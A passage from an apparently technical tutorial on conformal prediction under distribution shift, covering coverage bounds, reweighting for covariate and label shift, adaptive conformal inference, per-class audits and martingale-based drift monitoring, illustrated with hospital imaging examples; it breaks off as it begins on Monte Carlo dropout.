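Coverage after a shift is the share of the new cases' true-answer scores at or below a threshold that came from the old ones. This share can change by at most the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and "the score is at or below the threshold" is one such event. Hence:

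coverage after the shift ≥ coverage before the shift − total variation distance

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, give a short proof that also averages over calibration sets. If the nominal level is 90% and the distance is 0.15, coverage is at least 75%.

The invented figures below show two hospital wards, each at that distance from the calibration data. The threshold is 0.62. Within each range, the scores have the same distribution in the calibration data and both wards, so a ward's distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between its column and the calibration column.

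| Score of the true label | Calibration data | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.30 | 60% | 50% | 45% |
| 0.30 to 0.62 | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Above 0.62 | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Coverage | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Coverage in ward A falls by the full 15 percentage points. The scores in ward B have shifted just as far, but only below the threshold, so coverage there stays at 90%.

The bound depends on the images only through their scores. Suppose a new scanner prints the date in the corner of every image. Anyone could tell the new images from the old ones, so the distance between the two image distributions is 1, the maximum. But if the network ignores the corner, the scores stay the same, and so does coverage.

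The loss matters most when the nominal level is high, because it is subtracted from that level. At 99%, a distance of 0.05 can raise the share of misses from 1% to 6%.

### Giving recent data more weight

When data drift over time, last week's scans probably resemble tomorrow's more than last year's do. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives each calibration case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which the user must choose without looking at the data. The new case gets a weight of 1 and a score of infinity, because its true score is unknown. The threshold is the smallest score at which the cumulative share of the total weight reaches 1 − α. With all weights equal to 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

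Their theorem limits the loss for any data, including data that depend on one another:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · d(R, Rⁱ)

Here w̃ᵢ is case i's share of the total weight, R is the list of all n + 1 scores, and Rⁱ is the list after case i and the new case are swapped. The total variation distance d measures how much the swap changes the distribution of the list. If the data are exchangeable, the swap leaves this distribution unchanged, so the loss is zero whatever the weights.

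For independent cases, d is at most twice the distance between case i and the new case. This makes the theorem weaker than the simple bound after a single abrupt change. If all the calibration cases are at a distance of 0.15 from the new case, the theorem guarantees only about 62% coverage, compared with 75% from the simple bound. However, the theorem allows the distance to differ from case to case, so the user can give little weight to the cases that have probably changed most.

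Suppose each case gets 0.99 times the weight of the one after it. If the distribution moves by at most ε with each case, coverage falls by at most 2ε/(1 − 0.99), which is two percentage points for ε = 0.0001. If the distribution changed abruptly k cases ago, coverage falls by at most 0.99ᵏ, which is 37 points after 100 cases and 5 points after 300. A faster decay would shorten the recovery but base the threshold on fewer cases. With a factor of 0.99, even a very long archive is equivalent to only about 200 equally weighted cases. Giving every past case a weight of zero would avoid any loss of coverage but make the intervals infinitely long.

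Barber and colleagues tested these weights on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. At a nominal level of 90%, unweighted intervals had 85.2% coverage, while weighted ones had 89.0% and were 7% longer. After the researchers shuffled the records, the unweighted intervals reached 89.9%, which suggests that drift caused the shortfall. Fitting the prediction model itself with more weight on recent data gave 89.3% coverage with intervals shorter than the unweighted ones.

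A hospital can rarely use such a bound to work out its own coverage, because it doesn't know the distances. The bound depends on the scores of the true labels, which the hospital can't compute for new scans without labelling them. With enough labelled new scans, it could measure coverage directly without the bound. Unlabelled scans can show that the images have changed, but in general they don't show how the scores of the true labels have changed.

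The bound also does not show whether coverage will be too high or too low. Coverage falls if outcomes become noisier over time and rises if they become less noisy. Barber and colleagues say that rough knowledge, such as an expectation of gradual drift, is enough to choose sensible weights. But they add that if the new case is nothing like the old data, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

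### Reweighting after a covariate shift

A covariate shift leaves the relation between inputs and labels unchanged, so a user who knows how the inputs have changed can restore the coverage guarantee. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues do this in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) using the density ratio w(x), which is the density of input x in the new data divided by its density in the calibration data.

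Their derivation repeats the rank argument with unequal probabilities. Suppose someone mixes the n calibration cases with the new case and forgets which one is new. If the data are exchangeable, each case is the new one with probability 1/(n + 1). After a covariate shift, a case of a kind that has become more common is more likely to be the new one. The likelihood that case i is new and the others are old equals the likelihood that all n + 1 are old, multiplied by w(xᵢ). The labels do not affect this comparison, because their relation to the inputs is the same in both populations. Dividing by the total over all cases gives the probability that case i is the new one:

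pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁))

The new score is therefore a random draw from the n + 1 scores with these probabilities. The threshold is the smallest score at which the cumulative probability reaches 1 − α, again with the new case's score set to infinity.

Suppose people over 65 make up half of a clinic's patients but three quarters of the patients at a new hospital. The density ratio is 1.5 for patients over 65 and 0.5 for younger ones. Only the relative sizes matter, so weights of 3 and 1 give the same result. The clinic has five calibration scans and wants 60% coverage. The next patient at the hospital is over 65.

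| Score | Patient | Weight | Cumulative share, unweighted | Cumulative share, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Under 65 | 1 | 17% | 8% |
| 0.20 | Under 65 | 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 0.30 | Over 65 | 3 | 50% | 42% |
| 0.40 | Under 65 | 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.70 | Over 65 | 3 | 83% | 75% |
| Infinite | New patient, over 65 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

Weighting raises the threshold from 0.40 to 0.70. As Angelopoulos and Bates explain, the threshold rises if hard inputs become more common and falls if easy ones do. The threshold also depends on the new patient's weight. For a patient under 65, the total weight is 10 instead of 12, and the cumulative share reaches 60% at a score of 0.40. At a nominal level of 80%, the threshold for a patient over 65 would be infinite, because the five calibration scores account for only 75% of the weight.

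The calibration data must also include every kind of input that occurs in the new data, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) repeats when it states the theorem. If the clinic had never scanned anyone over 65, no finite weight could make its scans represent the hospital's older patients.

Uneven weights have a further cost, because a few heavily weighted cases determine the threshold. A common rule of thumb gives the effective sample size as

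n_eff = (Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)²

For the five scans, the effective sample size is 81/21, or about 3.9. The reduction can be much larger. If patients over 80 make up 5% of 1,000 calibration scans but 50% of new cases, the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 190. At a nominal level of 90%, the standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets then rises from 0.9 to about 2.2 percentage points.

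Tibshirani and colleagues checked the rule on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, each with five input variables. They drew a test set in which some input values were more common than in the calibration data, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. At a nominal level of 90%, average coverage was 82.2% without weights and 90.8% with the true weights. Coverage varied more from trial to trial with weights, but the coverage of unweighted prediction on unshifted data varied by almost the same amount when the researchers cut its calibration set to the effective sample size.

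### Estimating the density ratio

In practice the user has to estimate the density ratio. A common method is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which needs no diagnoses. If it gives an input a probability p of being new, the weight is p/(1 − p). In the aerofoil experiment, Tibshirani and colleagues obtained an average coverage of 91.0% with weights from either logistic regression or random forests. The random forests sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers limited their probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Even so, the random forests produced some much longer intervals.

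An error in the weights directly affects the threshold. If the clinic in the example had estimated a weight of 1.5 for patients over 65 instead of 3, the cumulative share would have reached 60% at a score of 0.40, and the correction would have had no effect. Estimating the weights can also do harm when the data have not changed. Barber and colleagues point out that their fixed weights keep the full guarantee for exchangeable data, whereas the density-ratio method can lose it if the estimated weights wrongly indicate a shift.

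Estimating the weights is much harder with images than with five variables. A classifier can often tell two scanners' images apart almost perfectly from details that have nothing to do with disease. Its probabilities are then close to 0 or 1, so a few scans receive nearly all the weight.

In *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) learn a threshold h(x) that varies with the input, which avoids estimating the ratio r(x) for each input. They start from the fact that coverage on new data equals average coverage on old data with each case weighted by r(x). If r were known, the user could fit a threshold proportional to it with the lopsided loss used in quantile regression. At the minimum of that loss, the r-weighted coverage on old data is exactly 1 − α, so coverage on new data is too.

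Since r is unknown, Joshi and colleagues add a penalty that pulls a rescaled version of h towards it. The squared distance between a function h and r, averaged over old inputs, expands to

E_old[h²] − 2·E_old[r·h] + E_old[r²]

Weighting old inputs by r gives the same average as using new inputs, so the middle term equals −2·E_new[h]. The user can estimate this by averaging h over unlabelled new scans. The last term doesn't depend on h, so the minimisation can ignore it. The procedure therefore needs labelled old data and unlabelled data from both periods, but no estimate of r.

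With unlimited data, this method reaches nominal coverage if the thresholds it can learn form a linear class that includes r. With finite data, the theory adds an error term that the user can partly control through the strength of the penalty. Joshi and colleagues report better results than existing methods on crime statistics with many variables and on RxRx1, an image-classification benchmark. The method still assumes a covariate shift.

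Knowing the cause of a shift can make it much easier to correct for. Tibshirani and colleagues describe two hospitals whose patients differ only in how common some characteristic is, such as sex. If records within each sex are distributed the same way at both hospitals, the density ratio between the two populations depends only on their shares of women and men, so the second hospital has to report only one number, its share of women. Another approach, in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, is to choose a class of possible covariate shifts in advance and require coverage under all of them. The user does not need to know which of these shifts will occur, but the guarantee does not cover shifts outside the class.

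### Correcting for a label shift

A label shift changes only the class frequencies, so the appropriate weight for a case is the new frequency of its class divided by the old one. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, showed that such a shift can reduce coverage and that reweighting can correct the loss when unlabelled new data are available.

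In the earlier two-class example, pneumonia rose from 10% to 50% of scans and marginal coverage fell from 90% to 70%. Each pneumonia scan in the calibration set gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each healthy scan gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. When the procedure tests a candidate label for a new scan, it gives the scan that label's weight. Pneumonia scores now make up half the total weight, which raises the threshold and brings marginal coverage back to 90%. Coverage can still differ between classes, for example 98% for healthy scans and 82% for pneumonia.

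The clinic can often estimate the new frequencies without labels. Suppose its network flags 80% of pneumonia scans and 10% of healthy ones, and that it now flags 45% of all scans. If π is the new share of pneumonia, then 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.45, which gives π = 0.5. This calculation would fail if the network flagged both classes equally often. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) gives the general condition that the input distributions of the classes must be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise, different class frequencies could produce the same unlabelled data.

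Mondrian calibration sets a separate threshold for each class. A label shift leaves the distribution of scores within each class unchanged, so these thresholds stay valid without an estimate of the class frequencies. Reweighting is useful when classes are too rare for separate thresholds, because it pools the scores from all classes.

Both corrections fail if the scans within a class change. For instance, if the new pneumonia patients are older and their scans are harder to read, their scores will be higher than the calibration patients' scores, and the old pneumonia threshold will be too low.

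### Thresholds for bounded but unknown shifts

A user who can't describe a shift may still be willing to assume a limit on its size. If the total variation distance between old and new scores is at most δ, calibrating at 1 − α + δ guarantees coverage of 1 − α after the shift. For 90% coverage and δ = 0.05, the user calibrates at 95%. With normally distributed errors, this makes intervals 19% longer than calibrating at 90%. With δ = 0.09 the level is 99% and the intervals are 57% longer, and at δ = 0.10 they are infinite. The distance of 0.15 in the opening example is too large for this correction to give a useful interval.

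The threshold is finite if there is a limit on how much more common any score can become. If no range of scores becomes more than twice as common, the share of misses can at most double, so calibrating at 95% restores the guarantee of 90% coverage. If scores can become up to ten times as common, the same guarantee requires calibrating at 99%.

Barber and colleagues describe a more general method by Cauchois and colleagues (2020), which assumes that the new distribution lies within a chosen f-divergence of the old one. The f-divergences are a family of measures that includes total variation. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, note that such worst-case methods produce larger prediction sets by design. The sets must be large enough for the worst permitted shift even if the actual shift is harmless, and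 the coverage guarantee no longer holds if the actual shift exceeds the limit.

Correia and Louizos use unlabelled new data to avoid choosing a limit in advance. A classifier gives every possible label a score, so the score of the unknown true label must lie between the lowest and the highest. If a scan's three labels have scores of 0.48, 0.60 and 0.92, the true label's score is between 0.48 and 0.92. Across all the new scans, the unknown distribution of true-label scores therefore lies between the distribution of the lowest scores and the distribution of the highest scores.

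Correia and Louizos use these two distributions to derive an upper limit on the average coverage gap across all nominal levels from 0 to 100%. One version of the limit uses an optimal transport distance, which is the smallest average amount the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. An algorithm then adjusts the weights of the calibration scores to make the limit as small as possible, and the weighted scores give the new threshold.

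The lowest and highest scores can be far apart, which makes the limit loose. Correia and Louizos therefore also tried two other scores, one for a label drawn using the network's own probabilities and one for a label drawn uniformly at random. The true scores are not guaranteed to lie between these two, though they usually did in the tests.

The tests used 300 calibration images and 300 unlabelled new ones, with a nominal coverage of 90%. The two datasets were iWildCam, which contains wildlife photographs, and ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs. The table gives average coverage and the average number of labels per prediction set.

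| Threshold | Wildlife photographs | Mild corruption | Severe corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.6%, 24.4 labels | 78.7%, 2.7 labels | 29.8%, 3.3 labels |
| Estimated density ratios | 80.3%, 25.8 labels | 84.0%, 5.3 labels | 48.2%, 29.4 labels |
| Optimal transport, lowest and highest scores | 85.2%, 37.5 labels | 92.7%, 17.8 labels | 74.7%, 151.4 labels |
| Optimal transport, random labels | 88.2%, 46.2 labels | 94.8%, 29.4 labels | 84.0%, 265.5 labels |
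| Best possible, with new labels | 90.0%, 51.6 labels | 89.8%, 10.7 labels | 89.7%, 338.6 labels |

Under mild corruption, the random-label version overshot the nominal coverage level and so returned nearly three times as many labels as necessary. Under severe corruption, the prediction sets were wide mostly because the network could not recognise the images. Even with a threshold based on new labels, the sets had to include 339 of the 1,000 classes.

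None of the optimal-transport coverage figures is guaranteed. The algorithm minimises an upper bound on an average over all nominal levels, and that bound can be loose at the level the user wants. Correia and Louizos also warn that the correction can do worse than no correction when there is little or no shift, and they advise users to check for a shift first.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

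A better algorithm cannot fully remove this uncertainty. Han and colleagues prove that two new populations can look identical without labels and still need different class thresholds (Proposition 2). This holds even with unlimited labelled data from before the shift and unlimited unlabelled data from after it.

A small example with two groups of scans shows why. Of every 100 scans in a new ward, 80 come from a fixed scanner and 20 from a portable one. The network gives pneumonia a probability of 50% on every fixed-scanner scan and 10% on every portable one, so the pneumonia label has a score of 0.50 or 0.90. Half of the fixed-scanner scans show pneumonia. The hospital doesn't know which of two situations it is in:

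- Staff use the portable scanner for routine checks, and none of its 20 scans show pneumonia. All 40 pneumonia scans have a score of 0.50, so a pneumonia threshold of 0.50 is enough.
- Staff use the portable scanner for patients too ill to move, and all 20 of its scans show pneumonia. There are now 60 pneumonia scans, and a threshold of 0.50 covers only 40 of them, or 67%. For 90% class coverage, the threshold must rise to 0.90.

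The images are the same in both situations, so the hospital cannot learn which threshold it needs by collecting more of them. A procedure that is safe in both must cover 54 of the 60 pneumonia scans in the second situation. Even if it covers all 40 from the fixed scanner, it has to include "pneumonia" for at least 14 of the 20 portable ones. Without labels, it must do the same in the first situation, where those 14 labels are all wrong and add an average of 0.14 unnecessary labels per scan.

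This trade-off applies to every procedure, including those that make random choices or do not use thresholds. The proposition rules out only sets that are valid in both situations and as small as possible in each. Sets that are valid in both but larger remain possible, since a procedure that always returned both labels would have full coverage in both situations.

Han and colleagues name several assumptions under which the result does not apply, because each limits which new populations are possible. Under a covariate shift, the calibration data show how often a portable scan indicates pneumonia, provided they include similar scans. Under a label shift, the data show what share of pneumonia scans should look like portable ones. A known limit on how much more common any combination of scan and diagnosis can become may also rule out one of the situations.

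The hospital can sometimes use unlabelled scans to rule out a label shift, but not to confirm one. Under a label shift, the new scans must be a mixture of the old classes, but scans that fit such a mixture could still have different diagnoses. A covariate shift is even harder to check, because it allows any change in how common the different kinds of scan are. The hospital therefore has to label some of the new scans or justify its assumption from what it knows about the ward, such as which patients staff send to the portable scanner.

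## Restoring and monitoring coverage with labels gathered in use

A hospital that learns the true diagnoses of some new patients can use them to correct its conformal threshold without knowing what kind of shift occurred, and to detect when coverage has fallen. For both uses, the labels must arrive soon enough to be useful, and the labelled patients must be representative of the rest.

### Adjusting the level after every case

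Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, consider data that arrive one case at a time, with each true answer known before the next prediction. Their method replaces the fixed α with a working value α(t), which it updates after every case:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here err(t) is 1 if the latest set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. The step size γ was 0.005 in their experiments. With a target of α = 0.1, a miss lowers the working value by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. Lowering the working value raises the threshold and widens the sets.

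The table follows a clinic with 999 calibration scores through the first cases after it replaces its scanner.

| Case | α(t) | Score used as threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 900th smallest | Miss |
| 2 | 0.0955 | 905th smallest | Miss |
| 3 | 0.0910 | 909th smallest | Hit |
| 4 | 0.0915 | 909th smallest | Miss |
| 5 | 0.0870 | 913th smallest | Hit |
| 6 | 0.0875 | 913th smallest | |

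Three misses in five cases have raised the working level only from 90% to 91.25%. If the new scanner triples the miss rate at every level the clinic might use, coverage starts at 70% and, on average, reaches 80% after 46 cases and 88% after about 150.

A larger step size speeds up recovery but makes the sets less stable. If the data don't change and the calibration scores are accurate, the coverage of the current threshold has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points with γ = 0.005 and 4.7 points with γ = 0.05. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row push α(t) from 0.1 to −0.035, and the next interval is infinite.

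The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If α(t) is below 0, the set contains every answer, so it cannot miss and α(t) must rise. If α(t) is above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and α(t) falls. The working value therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since its total change is γ times the sum of all the differences α − err(t), that sum is limited too, which gives

|share of misses in T cases − α| ≤ (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (Tγ)

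With a starting value of 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the right-hand side is 0.181 after 1,000 cases and 0.018 after 10,000. After 1,000 cases, the bound therefore guarantees only that coverage has averaged at least 71.9%. After 10,000, average coverage must lie between 88.2% and 91.8%.

### What a long-run average leaves open

The guarantee doesn't ensure 90% coverage for any particular patient or day, and it can hold even when every set is useless. Suppose the clinic keeps its old calibration scores, and the new scanner is so different that every true label's score exceeds all of them. Every set with a finite threshold then misses the true label. The working value falls for 23 cases, until the threshold becomes infinite and the sets contain every label. From then on the procedure repeats a cycle of nine sets with every label and one set that misses, which gives a long-run coverage of exactly 90%.

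The guarantee also does not apply to each group separately, because the same working value is used for all patients. As with any marginal guarantee, coverage for a rare class can be far lower than the nominal level. Gibbs and Candès prove that coverage stays near the nominal level on average at each step if the best working value moves slowly, but only under a simplified model of how the data drift.

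The method did much better in their tests than the worst case. They predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks, refitting the prediction model each day to the previous 1,250 trading days. Over two-year windows, coverage with the adaptive level varied no more than it would if each interval missed independently with a probability of 10%. With a fixed level, coverage fell far below 90% for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They also predicted 2020 vote totals for about 3,000 US counties, ordered from east to west to imitate election night. Coverage with the fixed level dropped at each change of time zone, while coverage with the adaptive level stayed near 90%.

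Coverage still depended on the choice of score. For the stocks, Gibbs and Candès divided each error by the predicted volatility. When they used the raw error instead, coverage fluctuated much more, even with the adaptive level.

A user has to choose γ before knowing how fast the data will change. In a follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), the same two researchers tune this step size during use so the method can react to slow and sudden changes. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) lists later extensions by Zaffran and colleagues (2022), Bhatnagar and colleagues (2023) and Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023 and 2024). The 2025 paper describes the original guarantee as weaker than the usual one, because coverage holds only on average over the data stream.

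The true values of stock prices and election counts are known within a day. A clinic that scans 30 patients a day and waits ten days for biopsy results, however, will scan 300 patients before it can make its first correction. If coverage has dropped to 70%, about 90 of those patients' prediction sets will not contain the correct diagnosis. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed and batched labels as an open problem.

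Selective labelling can do more damage than delayed labelling. If the clinic orders a biopsy only when "malignant" is in the prediction set, a cancer that the set leaves out never produces a label, so the update never counts it as a miss. Because too few misses are recorded, α(t) rises, the sets shrink, and more cancers go unrecorded. To avoid this, the clinic would have to find out the true diagnosis for a random sample of all its patients, for example through later follow-up.

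### Auditing every class

Han and colleagues proved that unlabelled data cannot in general determine class thresholds after a shift, and they propose a labelled audit of the new population. The audit sets a separate threshold for each class and guarantees, with a chosen confidence 1 − δ, that all the thresholds are high enough at once.

For a class with m audited cases, the procedure sorts the scores of the true label and uses the k-th smallest as the threshold. It chooses the smallest k for which

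P(Bin(m, 1 − α) ≥ k) ≤ δ / (2K)

where K is the number of classes and Bin(m, 1 − α) is the number of successes in m independent trials that each succeed with probability 1 − α. At α = 0.10, a threshold is too low only if k or more of the m scores fall below the value that 90% of the class's scores do not exceed. The binomial formula gives the probability of that event. Dividing δ among the classes keeps the total risk over all of them below δ.

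If even the largest score fails the test, the threshold is infinite, and the class appears in every prediction set. A finite threshold therefore requires (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ/(2K). For 60 classes, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.05/120 = 0.000417. Since 0.9⁷³ = 0.000457 and 0.9⁷⁴ = 0.000411, the minimum is 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in all. Ordinary Mondrian calibration needs only nine per class, but its guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. With 600 classes, the minimum of 74 would rise only to 96 per class.

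With the minimum number of labels, the threshold is finite but may still be far too high. With 149 labels in a class, the audit uses the 146th smallest score, while Mondrian calibration on the same labels uses the 135th. Han and colleagues compared the two methods on a 60-class dataset of recorded human actions. The audit's prediction sets were 4.4 times as large as Mondrian calibration's with 79 labels per class, 2.9 times with 99 and 2.3 times with 149. To halve the error in the thresholds, a user needs about four times as many labels.

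Rare classes require more labeling because new photographs arrive undiagnosed, so nobody can pick out 74 melanomas in advance. If melanoma makes up 0.2% of new cases, a dermatologist has to diagnose 37,000 on average to find 74. Han and colleagues' formula, which also allows for chance variation in the sample, roughly doubles that number. They simulated the problem with 345 classes, each needing at least 91 labels, where the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. After they labeled 345 × 91 = 31,395 randomly drawn examples, 59% of the thresholds were still infinite on average.

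The audit's guarantee requires independent draws from all the cases in each class. Labeling only the photographs that the network flags as possible melanoma finds melanomas faster, but it leaves out those to which the network gave a low probability. These have the highest scores, so omitting them would make the threshold too low for the cases that most need a high one.

### Predicting where the network fails

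A hospital with a few hundred new labels can't audit 60 classes, but it can recalibrate a single threshold. Recalibrating restores marginal coverage but doesn't make the network better at recognising unfamiliar images, so the misses may cluster among those images. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use part of the new labels to learn where the network makes errors.

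They split the labelled cases into two halves. On the first half they record whether the network's top label was right and train a second model, the audit model, to predict this. Its inputs include the network's highest probability, the distance of the new image from the training images and, for networks that support it, the variance over Monte Carlo dropout passes. The second half serves as the calibration set. The audit model can influence the prediction sets in two ways:

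- It can replace the network's probabilities. If the network's answer is "tumour" and the audit model gives that answer a 70% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 70% for tumour and 30% for healthy tissue. Ordinary split conformal prediction then uses them for its scores. The guarantee is for marginal coverage only.
- It can define groups, such as cases with a predicted chance of at most 70% and cases above it. Calibration then guarantees coverage within each group, as in Mondrian calibration. The full version uses five overlapping cut-offs from 50% to 90%.

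The second guarantee applies to the groups that the audit model identifies as hard, which may differ from the truly hard groups. Zhou and colleagues prove that the loss of coverage in a truly hard group is at most (1 + α) times the share of all cases that the audit model misgroups, divided by the hard group's share of all cases. If a tenth of patients are hard and the audit model misgroups 2% of all patients, coverage for hard patients could be as low as 90 − 1.1 × 2/0.1 = 68%.

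They tested the method on populations in which 10% of cases had shifted. The table shows coverage for the hardest cases and average set size over all cases, with 2,000 new labels and a nominal level of 90%. Marginal coverage was about 90% or slightly higher for every method. The tissue images come from Camelyon17, a tumour-detection benchmark with data from several hospitals, and the photographs come from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

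| Method | Artificial data, 5 classes | Tissue images, 2 classes | Photographs, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, new threshold | 46.5%, 1.21 labels | 24.1%, 1.04 labels | 45.8%, 1.93 labels |
| Retrained network | 69.7%, 2.26 labels | 91.1%, 1.13 labels | 81.0%, 5.59 labels |
| Audit model replaces probabilities | 86.8%, 1.75 labels | 89.7%, 1.03 labels | 88.8%, 3.53 labels |
| Audit model defines groups | 92.8%, 1.91 labels | 87.9%, 1.06 labels | 80.3%, 2.70 labels |

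With a new threshold alone, coverage of hard cases can be very poor, as the first row shows. The audit model raised their coverage by at least 34 percentage points on every dataset, with almost no increase in average set size on the tissue images. However, retraining did as well on those images. With only 200 labels it did better, covering 85.8% of the hardest tissue images against 74.5% for the groups, although its sets were larger (1.39 labels against 1.12). The comparison may also favor the audit model, because the retrained network learned from only half of the new labels. Fine-tuning the original network might have been a stronger baseline.

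Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation is the quality of the audit model, especially with very few labels. The guarantee would also no longer hold if the distribution shifted again after calibration.

### Raising an alarm when the data change

Continuous monitoring needs a different kind of test than a one-time check does. A hospital that ran a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week would eventually get a false alarm. The methods below limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the user checks.

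Conformal test martingales, developed by Vovk and others, treat monitoring as a series of bets. When a new case's label arrives, the procedure calculates a p-value, the share of all scores so far that are at least as high as the new one, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that they are not. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use a bet that multiplies the capital by

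1 + ε(p − 0.5)

with ε = −1 for a bet on small p-values and ε = 1 for a bet on large ones. After a shift that makes scores higher, the p-values might be 0.02, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.60. A gambler who keeps ε at −1 multiplies the capital by 1.48, 1.40, 1.46 and 0.90, and ends with 2.72.

With exchangeable data the average multiplier is 1, so no betting strategy has an expected gain. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the capital ever reaching c times its starting value is at most 1/c. If an alarm is set to go off at 100 times the starting capital, the chance that it ever does so while the data are exchangeable is at most 1%. If a shift raises the share of misses from 10% to 25% by making high scores more common, a gambler who always bets on small p-values needs roughly 190 labelled cases to reach that level.

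An alarm shows that the data are no longer exchangeable, but coverage may be unchanged or even better. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore monitor the loss itself, for example the share of prediction sets that miss the true label. They calculate an upper confidence limit for this share on the old data and a lower confidence limit for it on the new data, and raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower limit is built to hold at all times simultaneously, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ.

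For instance, if 100 of 1,000 old prediction sets missed the true label, a standard inequality gives an upper limit of 14.3% on the miss rate, with 97.5% confidence. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm sounds when the lower limit for new cases passes 19.3%. Bounds that account for the variance of the losses are tighter and allow an earlier alarm.

If the data keep drifting, the test tracks the average loss since monitoring began, which can hide a late change. After 10,000 cases with 10% misses, a jump to 30% would take about 8,700 further cases to bring the average up to 19.3%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a separate test at every time point, which reacts faster but requires more computation as time passes. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related procedure, shifts that raise the loss more are detected sooner on average.

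Prinster and colleagues instead change what the martingale tests. They weight the calibration scores by estimated density ratios, as in the correction for covariate shift, and bet against the resulting p-values. The capital should grow only if the relation between inputs and labels has changed or the estimated weights are wrong. A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, starts the reweighting and helps identify the cause of an alarm. If both martingales grow, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting. If only the weighted one grows, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed.

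| Monitor | What it detects | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Needs labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal test martingale | Any change in the scores | At most 1/c | Yes |
| Input-only martingale | Any change in the inputs | At most 1/c | No |
| Weighted martingale | A change that reweighting does not correct | At most 1/c | Yes |
| Risk tracking | A loss above the tolerated level | At most δ | Yes, some |

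The original theorem for weighted martingales omitted a condition on how new cases may depend on earlier ones. Prinster and colleagues added it after finding a counterexample. They say that the covariate-shift test meets the condition and that their experiments are unaffected.

One experiment changed the mix of people in a US survey of medical spending without harming coverage. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. On three datasets with a harmful change in the relation between inputs and labels, the weighted martingales needed an average of 116 to 190 cases to raise an alarm, while risk tracking needed 537 to 803. Both methods had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

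Much of that advantage disappeared under a looser standard that allows one false alarm per 20,000 cases on average. The delays were then 102 to 156 cases for the martingales and 111 to 193 for risk tracking, which was slightly faster on one dataset. Since risk tracking also ignores every kind of harmless change, it seems the better choice for a user who can accept occasional false alarms and has the computing time.

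All these delays are measured in labelled cases. On one of the three datasets, the average delay was 173 labels. A hospital that sees 100 patients a day, obtains true diagnoses for a random 20 of them and waits ten days for the results would need nearly 19 days to collect that many, and by then it would have seen almost 1,900 patients since the change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) aims to shorten such delays by supplementing scarce true labels with predicted ones, while controlling false alarms. If the hospital obtained diagnoses only for patients whose doctors had queried the network's answer, the measured share of misses would probably be too high, and the limit on false alarms would no longer hold.

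## Monte Carlo dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

Unlike conformal prediction, Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty from the training data and assumptions about the network. It approximates a Bayesian calculation that cannot be done exactly for a large network. The derivation does not specify the dropout rate, so the user must choose it, and that choice largely determines how large the estimated uncertainty is.

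### The Bayesian predictive distribution

Ordinary training finds one setting of the weights that fits the data. A Bayesian analysis considers every possible setting and gives each one a probability. It starts from a prior p(ω), a distribution over the weights ω chosen before anyone looks at the data. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels if those weights were the right ones, and rescales the result so that it totals 1. This gives the posterior p(ω | D), where D is the training data. The prediction for a new input x is an average over the posterior:

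p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | D) dω

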